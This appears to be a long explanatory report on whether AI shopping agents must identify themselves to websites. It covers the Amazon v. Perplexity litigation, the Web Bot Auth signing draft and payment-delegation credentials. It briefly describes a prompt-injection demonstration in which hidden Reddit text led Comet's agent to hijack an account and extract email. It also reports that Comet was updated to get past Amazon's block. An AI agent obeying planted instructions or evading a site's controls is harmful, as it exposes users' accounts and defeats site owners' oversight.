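Adler and colleagues accept that this will happen. They aim to limit how many people one person can pretend to be, since a romance scammer with one profile will find fewer victims than a scammer with a thousand. Sites that want to keep agents out would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. If a site welcomes agents, it could show separately that a real person is responsible for the account and that an AI writes its messages.

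The limit on accounts per person protects better against networks of false accounts than against one persuasive agent. A verified user could have her agent argue with thousands of people, one at a time, from a single account. The forum could limit how many messages each person sends, as Exa limits searches, but a low limit would also affect people who write a lot without an agent.

Honest users of agents could benefit because they could prove they are not a bot network without giving their names. In the restaurant example, a booking site could let each person's agents hold only one table on Saturday night. A reseller would need to rent a credential for every additional table, while the diner's agent could book without revealing who she was. But the restaurant could not bill her for a missed booking unless someone knew her name.

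## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether a shopping agent must identify itself to a website

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. Amazon knows the customer's name, address and card number, but not whether the customer or an AI agent is using the account. State disclosure laws such as California's do not settle the dispute, because they protect people who deal with AI, and a shopping agent deals mostly with Amazon's software.

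### Amazon's demand

The two companies had clashed a year earlier. *Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025), gives Amazon's account. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was ordering goods for customers through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms.

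Perplexity later released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon noticed the agent in its store in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block.

In a letter of 31 October 2025, Kaba mainly demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agent whenever it operated in Amazon's store and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about what agents could do there. Amazon could still have shut the agent out even if Perplexity had complied.

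Amazon filed its complaint on 4 November. It accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human customer using Google's Chrome browser, because Comet sends websites the same user-agent string as Chrome. The shared string is weaker evidence of disguise than it sounds. Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that two other Chromium browsers, Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's string too. They do this because many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason.

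Compatibility explains why Comet uses Chrome's string when a person is browsing, but not why Perplexity could not add a separate signal when the Assistant takes over. If Kaba's account of what happened in August is right, Perplexity also wanted to get past Amazon's block.

### How Comet buys something

The lawsuit came to depend on which computers communicate with Amazon. If a customer has logged in to Amazon in Comet and asks the Assistant to buy batteries, it works roughly as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes:

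1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. An AI model there analyses the screenshot, and the servers return an instruction, such as to click a certain button.
3. Her browser carries out the instruction and sends the resulting request to Amazon.
4. Amazon sends a new page to her browser, and the cycle repeats until the Assistant has finished.

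The court found that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon receives each request from the customer's own computer, along with the cookies (small pieces of stored data) that keep her logged in. Perplexity doesn't need her password or cookies, but it may see her address or past orders in a screenshot of her account.

### The injunction and the Ninth Circuit's ruling

Canopy Management notes that Amazon's original complaint had two counts, one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and one under its Californian counterpart, the CDAFA. The CFAA, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

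On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents in those systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it about a week later.

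Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a service that caused messages to be sent on Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it, but Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Amazon could point to the same sequence in its own case: customers consented to Perplexity's access, Amazon objected and tried to block it, and Perplexity worked around the block.

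On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously set the injunction aside. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they concluded the customer accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Supreme Court had described access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of it. The judges reasoned that the Assistant could not do this in the legal sense, because the CFAA punishes persons and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers either, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions was not entry.

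The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had mostly analysed whether Power had permission and had assumed, with little discussion, that Power was the one accessing Facebook. They also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does more, because it can click and buy. But neither Perplexity's servers nor BrandTotal's contacted the platform's servers, which Ropes & Gray consider decisive.

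The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer could not be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer, and Amazon would probably be no happier. The article also gives a reason to doubt the court's approach, which is that the computer sending a request does not reliably show who decided to send it. A company could send its own requests through customers' computers, and most technologists would then say that the company was visiting the site.

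The part of the ruling on California law looks more vulnerable, because the CDAFA also covers "causing to be accessed". Perplexity's instructions arguably cause every click the Assistant makes, but the judges held that the customer was still the relevant person.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawsuits, reports that Amazon's expert could not fully replicate the claimed security risks. The judges thought customers disappointed by a purchase would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

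On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. Amazon argued in its petition that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

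### The amended complaint and the block on Muse

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This could matter a lot if the statement concerned how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling rested on the evidence available at an early stage. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

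The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, which also makes phone calls. Users saw a message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

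The August ruling did not prevent this block. The judges decided that Perplexity probably does not break two computer-access laws by offering Comet, but they did not require Amazon to serve Comet's users. Rijo (2026) overstates the ruling in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by writing that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The ruling concerned one product, and retailers can still use software to turn agents away.

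### What the court did not decide

The judges did not decide whether an agent must identify itself to a website. They found that the customer was accessing Amazon, so the argument over Comet's user-agent string did not affect the result. The original complaint also cited the CFAA's separate fraud provision, alleging that Perplexity had hidden its agent's activity to obtain data. That claim was more directly about disguise, but Amazon did not press it on appeal.

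ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other open questions, including whether Perplexity lacked authorisation and whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in Kieran McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

They left room for contracts in a footnote, which preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Amazon's Conditions of Use already require agents to identify themselves, so Amazon could try to enforce that term against a customer or close her account. Enforcing it against Perplexity is harder, because a contract usually binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon might argue that Perplexity accepted the terms when it managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024, or that it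 encourages customers to break their own agreements with Amazon.

A website's user agreement can matter even when the CFAA probably does not apply. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the data company hiQ that collecting public data from LinkedIn probably did not violate the CFAA. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Website owners could also sue over agents for unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property), according to Ropes & Gray.

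The ruling may also shift legal risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. A hacking claim is less likely to succeed because, under *Van Buren*, people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. A contract claim is more plausible, but to prove one, Amazon might need records of what the customer asked for and what the agent did. HaystackID notes that many of these records could be on the AI company's servers.

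Agents that run on a company's own servers raise a different question, because there the company's computers contact Amazon:

| Design | What contacts Amazon | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | The customer's browser | The customer probably accesses Amazon |
| Agent whose AI model also runs on the customer's computer | The customer's browser | Probably the same |
| Agent that logs in to the customer's account from the company's servers | The company's servers | Undecided, with more risk for the company |

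This gives developers a reason to run agents through customers' browsers, even if the purchase would be the same either way. Agents run this way could also be harder to identify, because their requests come from the same computer and account as the customer's own.

### Why Amazon wants to know

Security is Amazon's best reason, because Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions. Those instructions let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from their Gmail. On Amazon, someone could hide instructions in a product photo to make the agent buy that product or post a fake review.

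If Amazon knew an agent was active, it could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, or block an agent with a known flaw. Educated Guesswork questions whether this explains the lawsuit, because flaws in ordinary browsers can also let attackers act as the customer. But it acknowledges that criminals might use prompt injection against shoppers if it became easy and cheap, whereas a serious browser flaw is usually too valuable to use for stealing an iPad.

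A label could help with fraud and disputed orders too. If a customer denies having ordered a television, Amazon would at least know whether to ask what her agent did. Without a label, a retailer looking for stolen accounts might mistake an honest customer's agent for a thief's software.

Advertising gives Amazon a mixed motive for wanting agents to identify themselves. Sellers pay for prominent "sponsored" listings, and if an agent clicks on one, a seller could pay for a click that no person made. A label would let Amazon exclude such clicks, and also identify visitors who are likely to ignore its advertisements. In the letter, Kaba complains that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and that it does not offer to add a product to an existing delivery, but does not make the advertising argument.

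Amazon also claims a right to know and control who is using its private servers. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro, where Perplexity placed orders through its own accounts, but it fits Comet less well because the customer uses her own account and Amazon deals with her directly.

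### Why Perplexity and its supporters object

*Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* reports Perplexity's argument that an agent acting on a person's instructions has the "same permissions" as that person. In its post "Bullying is Not Innovation", reproduced in Sneos' *intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), the company compares software to a wrench and says that agents are now also becoming a form of labour. On this reasoning, if a shopper can send an assistant to the shops with her card, a shop should not be able to forbid her from sending software instead.

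Educated Guesswork, whose author used to work at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, bases this argument on the history of the web. Browsers let people block advertisements, enlarge text or have pages read aloud without the website's permission. If a retailer can use its terms to dictate how an agent behaves, another site could use its terms to forbid ad blockers and sue any browser maker that included one.

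The comparison to an ad blocker is limited because an ad blocker changes what a person sees, while an agent can spend her money, and a hijacked agent can spend it on something she never wanted. The shopper's right to choose her software is a good reason not to let Amazon block it, but a weaker reason to keep Amazon from knowing when she uses it.

A veto is more worrying when the website competes with the agent. Perplexity told the court that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. An agent can rank products by what the customer asked for and skip the sponsored ones, so Amazon could lose money even when the agent makes a good purchase. Perplexity has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has support from groups that don't sell shopping agents. EFF complained after the ruling that big companies too often use the CFAA to "bully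 upstarts and innovators". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

Amazon also had allies, including the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group that filed a brief supporting it. Many publishers depend on advertising, so they too could lose income if agents, rather than people, read their pages.

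### When identification leads to blocking

Perplexity has good reason to fear that Amazon would use a label to block the Assistant, because Amazon told the court that an identifying user-agent string would let it do so. A duty to identify could therefore act as a ban on agents wherever a website's owner doesn't want them. Similarly, some businesses hang up when they learn that a caller is AI.

Blocking agents that identify themselves also rewards developers whose agents hide what they are. A customer who wants an agent to compare kettles at six shops may switch to a concealed one if the honest agent cannot use the largest shop. Concealment is not a permanent solution, since Amazon detected both Comet and Muse without their makers' help. But Comet's new version in August 2025 showed how quickly a developer can respond, and each round of detection and response costs both companies money.

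A small shop that turns agents away may lose the sale to a competitor, so it has a reason to admit them. Amazon has less reason to, because it can expect many customers to come back and shop for themselves. If Amazon admits only agents whose makers accept its terms, it could require those agents to show sponsored products or send it data, and the customer's agent would then be working partly for Amazon.

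Lawmakers could require shopping agents to identify themselves and also limit when retailers may block them. Large retailers might be allowed to exclude an agent for a security flaw, fraud or excessive traffic, but not for ignoring advertisements. Someone would have to judge whether a security objection was genuine, which is difficult when the retailer holds most of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit did not find Amazon's security evidence persuasive.

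The label's content would matter too. If it revealed only that an AI agent was active, Amazon could ask for extra confirmation of a purchase but could not single out a competitor's product. It also could not exclude one insecure agent without excluding them all. A label that named Comet would let Amazon exclude it for being insecure, but also for being a competitor's product. Either label would have to be harder to fake than a user-agent string, and developers are trying to do this by having agents sign their web requests.

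## Web Bot Auth and the signing of agents' web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard for signing the requests that AI agents and other automated programs send to websites. The signature lets a shop check, for example, that a visit comes from OpenAI's agent and not an impostor. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed the standard in May 2025, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

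### User-agent strings, addresses and robots.txt

Before signatures, websites identified programs mostly by their user-agent strings and where they connected from. But a program can send any user-agent string, and Perplexity's Comet sends the same one as Chrome. In the current draft of the standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) want agents to have a separate way to identify themselves, so that they can still send a browser's string where pages need it.

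A website also sees the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. The address is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, where customers share addresses and the cloud company reassigns them, so a list of an agent's addresses soon goes out of date. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive.

IP addresses are even less useful for identifying an agent that works in its user's own browser, as Comet does. The agent's requests come from the user's home connection, so a shop cannot block the agent by address without also blocking the user and probably everyone else in the house.

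Robots.txt is a text file in which a site lists, by name, which programs may visit which pages. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found one on about 94% of nearly 13 million sites. The file works only if a program reads and follows it, because it does not block access.

Site owners wrote these files mainly for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Companies disagree about whether the rules also cover an agent that opens one page because its user asked. PPC Land reports that three of the largest operators of AI assistants hold two incompatible positions. Staufer and colleagues note that Perplexity argues its assistant works like a human assistant and need not follow the file.

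### How signing works

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing parts of a web request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published that method as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Web Bot Auth adds rules about what an agent must sign and where a site can find the key to check it:

1. The agent's operator, the company that runs it, creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a "key directory", a short file on a website it controls.
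2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the directory's address.
3. The site fetches the directory, finds the right public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the directory for later visits.
4. The site decides whether to admit, limit or block the agent.

The operator and the site need no earlier agreement. The site can check signatures itself or leave this to a company like Cloudflare.

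### One signed request

Suppose a shopper's agent asks shop.example for a page about a kettle at noon UTC on 1 December 2026. Its operator publishes its keys at agent.example. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET /kettles/42` | The agent wants to read the page for kettle 42 |
| `Host: shop.example` | The request is for this shop |
| `Signature-Agent: "agent.example"` | The shop can find the operator's keys here |
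| `Signature-Input: "@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent"` | The signature covers the type of request, the shop's name, the page and the directory's address |
| `created=1796126400` | The agent signed at 12:00:00 (computers count the seconds since 1970) |
| `expires=1796126460` | The signature is valid until 12:01:00 |
| `keyid="ba3e..."` | A fingerprint of the public key shows the shop which key to use |
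| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The signature is meant for Web Bot Auth |
| `Signature: "x7Qp..."` | This is the signature itself |

The agent's software puts the covered parts, the two timestamps, the key's fingerprint and the tag into one block of text and signs it. The shop rebuilds the block from the request it received, and the signature check fails if anything differs.

Now suppose a thief gets a copy of the request, perhaps from a badly protected server log:

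| What the thief tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the copy to another shop | Fails | The other shop puts its own name in the block, so the signature doesn't match |
| Sending it to shop.example at 12:05 | Fails | It expired at 12:01 |
| Changing the expiry time to 12:10 | Fails | The signature covers the expiry time |
| Asking for a different page | Fails | The signature covers the page |
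| Signing a new request with the thief's own key | Fails | That key is not in agent.example's directory |
| Sending an exact copy to shop.example at 12:00:30 | Can succeed | Nothing has changed and the signature is still valid |

The shop can stop exact copies by requiring a one-off number in each request and refusing any number it has already seen, but the draft makes this optional. Rijo reports that Cloudflare does not check for repeats, so it advises operators to let signatures expire after about a minute. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours.

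The draft also lets a careless operator sign only the site's name and the directory's address, which is much less than the signature above covers. A thief could reuse such a signature for any page or action on that site, including submitting an order, until it expired. Even the fuller signature would not protect the contents of an order form unless the agent also signed a fingerprint of them.

A stolen private key is more dangerous than a copied request because the thief can sign new requests with it. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to update their copies. The sample directory in the draft lets sites store a copy for a day, so some could keep accepting the stolen key for that long.

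A failed check also differs from one the site could not complete. If agent.example is offline and the shop has no copy of its keys, Meunier and Major advise the shop to treat the request as "unverified", not as a forgery.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a private key matching a public key in agent.example's directory signed the covered parts of the request. If the shop knows which company controls agent.example, it can connect the visit to that company. The shop can also link today's visit to last week's, even if the company has changed its keys since, because the directory's address stays the same.

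The signature does not show that the company is honest. Anyone with a website can publish a key, and an operator that a shop has blocked can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

The signature does not identify the user. An operator can use one key for thousands of customers' agents, and the draft warns against tying keys to individuals because sites could use them to track people. An agent can sign a statement of its purpose, such as "comparing prices", but this only proves that it made the statement. The signature also does not show that the user agreed to a purchase, which requires separate credentials.

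Most web requests are unsigned, whether they come from people or programs, so a missing signature is not evidence that the visitor is human. According to the draft, a site learns nothing about the sender from the lack of a signature.

When an agent's users share a key, a site can't tell which of them is misbehaving. A shop that can recognise only Meta's agent Muse has to put up with the abuse or block every Muse user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers its customers a "Hashed User ID", which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take this kind of identification to standards bodies, but did not name the members.

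Requests from agents in a user's own browser are harder to sign. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of its Comet browser, somebody could extract it and sign requests as Comet. If each copy had its own key, sites could use the keys to track users. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign requests there, but it would do so only if it wanted sites such as Amazon to recognise its agent.

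Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns that an agent using a service may look like an ordinary logged-in customer. He recommends protecting the action itself, for example with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. These protections work whether or not the agent identifies itself.

### The standard's progress and who uses it

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, which its IETF working group can change. IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced the group in October 2025, with a plan to submit the main specification for approval by April 2026. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working draft only on 1 September 2026.

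Several companies have started signing anyway:

| Company | What it signs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT's agent | Other OpenAI products may not sign |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent | Google calls this experimental and advises sites to keep checking addresses first |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents | One key for the whole service; separate keys for customers are planned |
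| Meta | Some requests from Muse and a search crawler | Few requests so far, and no announcement |

Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026, about three weeks after Amazon blocked the agent and complained that it did not identify itself. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed the signatures. Segura gave no percentage but said so few requests were signed that sites still needed "fingerprinting", which looks for signs of automation in the visitor's browser.

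Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites that use its network, and DataDome can check Meta's signatures. According to Rijo's explainer, the web companies Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support. Browserbase, whose cloud browsers sign requests for other companies' agents, compares the signature to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

These companies have made progress since the latest AI Agent Index, which describes products at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 products in the index that signed its requests. They also found that most of the 30 had no documented practice of telling people they were AI.

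The index also found that the developers of 16 of the 30 agents made no clear public statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets access to sites. Six developers said that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but agents carrying out tasks for users often ignored it. Developers such as Browser Use, which advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human", have little reason to sign their agents' requests.

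Leon Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, concludes that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. The index supports this only indirectly, because it counts products, not traffic. If most agent visits came from a few products that sign all their requests, sites would be much better off than a count of 30 products suggests. Meta's small number of signed requests suggests that sites are not yet in that position.

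### Whether Cloudflare becomes a gatekeeper

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, employs one of the draft's two authors, and checks signatures for its customers. It also decides which agents to present to those customers as trustworthy. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a "signed agent" must have a valid signature and comply with the company's own policy.

Agent Community objects that this programme is centralised. Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents from its list if their traffic drops off. An agent that a student builds for a few friends could therefore sign every request correctly and still be unknown to much of the web.

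Members of the IETF working group raised similar concerns in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor warned that the overall effect could be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". He also gave the hypothetical example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, checking the price a shop shows to anonymous customers. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it a lower price or block it. There were so many objections that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and returned to discussing what problem the group was trying to solve.

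Thibault Meunier, the draft's Cloudflare author, replied that the group also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. Bots already have trouble getting access because security systems treat automation as a sign of abuse. At an earlier IETF meeting, slides about Google's reCAPTCHA test described agents as "guilty by association" and in need of special treatment to succeed. A signature lets honest developers distinguish their bots from abusive ones, and publishing a key costs much less than buying a block of addresses.

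Operators also don't need Cloudflare's permission to sign. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a common format for agents to publish their identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. Any site or security company could use it to build its own list.

This reply shows that anyone can sign, but Agent Community's objection is about whose signatures sites accept. A small shop will not investigate hundreds of unfamiliar operators, so it will probably use whatever list its security company provides. Under its charter, the working group is supposed to avoid bottlenecks and consider the openness of the web. But the charter excludes reputation from the group's work, so the standard will not determine who gets onto Cloudflare's list or how an operator can appeal.

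Cloudflare's power is limited in practice because people's browsers do not sign requests, so a site that refused all unsigned traffic would lose its human visitors. The site can refuse only the unsigned visitors it suspects are automated, and it still has to detect them. An agent that imitates a person well can therefore get in without Cloudflare's approval, while a small developer's honest agent may be refused if it lacks that approval. Signing can also hurt a well-known agent, since a dominant shop like Amazon could use the signature to block it.

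Site owners may be able to solve some of their problems without identifying visitors. Alissa Cooper asked at the November meeting whether site owners cared who ran a bot or only how it behaved. Cloudflare has itself written that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". An owner worried about overload, for example, can limit how many requests each visitor sends without knowing who the visitor is.

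*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites separate wanted traffic from unwanted traffic and limit its volume without tying a request to a particular sender. The agenda for the working group's July 2026 meeting gave the proposal 40 minutes, as much as the signing draft (IETF, 2026). The anonymous system would suit Consumer Reports' price-checking bot better, since the shop would not learn who sent it. It would be less useful to a retailer that needs to know which company's agent placed a disputed order.

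## Credentials that show what a user has authorised an agent to do

A shop can use a signed web request to identify which company's agent placed an order, but not to check whether the customer agreed to it. Several groups have designed credentials that record the customer's permission. Some cover any task an agent does through a user's accounts, and others cover only payments.

### Three tokens for one agent

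*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OpenID Connect, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". When someone uses such a button, a login provider (here, Google) issues a token, a small signed file that confirms who has logged in. South and colleagues keep this token and add two more.

Suppose a patient wants her agent to move a dental appointment. The clinic's software would receive three tokens:

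| Token | Who stands behind it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The login provider signs it | Who the patient is |
| Agent-ID token | The patient registers the agent with the login provider, which can then confirm its details | An identifier for the agent, and possibly its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The patient signs it | Digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, permission to view and move appointments, an expiry date, and an address for checking whether she has cancelled it |

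The patient may not notice the registration, because the company that supplies her agent could do it automatically.

The clinic's software checks her signature, confirms that the fingerprints match the other two tokens, and verifies those tokens with the login provider. It then compares the agent's request with the permission. The agent can move the appointment but cannot open her X-rays, even if a hostile web page causes it to try. If she cancels the delegation early, the agent may keep its access until the clinic next checks the address in the token and learns of the cancellation.

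The agent's token can also show the clinic what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine site with the doctor's own account. The site treats the agent as able to use every record, including a specialist's video, but the agent reads only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the token had listed this limit, the site could have prompted a human to watch the video.

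The main drawback is reduced privacy, because the login provider handles each check and could learn which clinics, shops and banks the agent visits. An agent could instead carry credentials that services can check without contacting a central company, and reveal only the facts each service needs. South and colleagues note that developers would then have to rebuild features OpenID Connect already has, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

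### Buying running shoes overnight

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls each signed permission a mandate. An "open" mandate sets limits before a specific order exists, and a "closed" mandate approves one order.

Suppose a runner asks her agent before bed to buy running shoes if it finds a pair for under $120. The purchase could work like this:

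1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the exact shoes it may buy, in her size, and two permitted shops. The payment mandate allows up to $119.99 from her card.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows her both mandates. She approves them with a face scan, the software behind the screen signs them, and she goes to sleep.
3. At 3 a.m. one of the shops cuts the price of a listed pair to $112. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of the order.
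4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's description, so a thief cannot use the payment mandate for a different order.
5. The wallet that holds her card checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
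6. The shop and the processor send signed receipts.

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so someone who copied them overnight could not use them.

| Document | Who signs it | What it shows | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The runner | Permitted shoes and shops | Shop |
| Open payment mandate | The runner | Permitted shops, card and maximum price | Wallet, payment processor and possibly the card network |
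| Order description | The shop | Shoes, price, delivery and returns policy | Agent, which returns it to the shop in the closed checkout mandate |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | Acceptance of this order | Shop |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | $112 to this shop from this card | Wallet, payment processor and possibly the card network |
| Checkout receipt | The shop | Whether the order succeeded | Agent |
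| Payment receipt | The payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded | Agent, wallet and possibly the card network |

The shop doesn't learn which other shop the runner approved, because the agent reveals only the entries that matter for this order. It also doesn't need to see her $119.99 limit. A shop that processes its own payments could see that limit, but only after it has signed the $112 price.

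Her bank can see the amount, the shop and the card, but not that she is buying shoes. According to PayPal's description of AP2's first version, the payment mandate also shows banks and card networks that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

### What the documents prove in a dispute

If the runner complains to her bank, the mandates and receipts can settle some questions but not others:

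| Her complaint | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| "I never asked for shoes" | She approved open mandates for them |
| "The shop charged me $150" | Her limit was $119.99 and the agreed price was $112 |
| "The shop sent the wrong colour" | Which pair the shop promised, but not what was in the box |
| "I wanted trail shoes" | Whether this pair was on the approved list, but not why the agent put it there |

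An open mandate in AP2 can be weak evidence that the user approved it, depending on who signed it. The user can sign with her own credential, such as one her bank issued, or the company behind the agent can sign for her after its screen records her approval. If the company signed and she denies having approved anything, the signature shows only that the company's system recorded an approval. The company must also keep the signing key away from the AI model, which could otherwise approve its own purchases.

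Her bank may also have only half of the evidence, because the shop and the agent keep the checkout documents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the technical specification, includes no automatic way to request them and sets no minimum time for keeping them. It leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss.

### Card networks and ChatGPT's checkout

AP2 is designed to limit what an agent can do without requiring anyone to vouch for the agent. Shops that want to deal only with trusted agents have to arrange that separately. Visa and Mastercard instead start by identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests so that a shop can recognise an agent Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers, so that the bank can tell an agent's purchase from one the customer made directly.

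OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed their Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a chatbot. The buyer confirms the order in ChatGPT, which gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount.

| Protocol | Who vouches for the agent | What the shop learns about the user | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Nobody has to | What the order requires | September 2025 |
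| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Possibly details that match her to an existing customer account | October 2025 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | What the order requires | April 2025 |
| OpenAI and Stripe | The shop deals with ChatGPT directly | Contact and delivery details | September 2025, first with Etsy sellers in the US |

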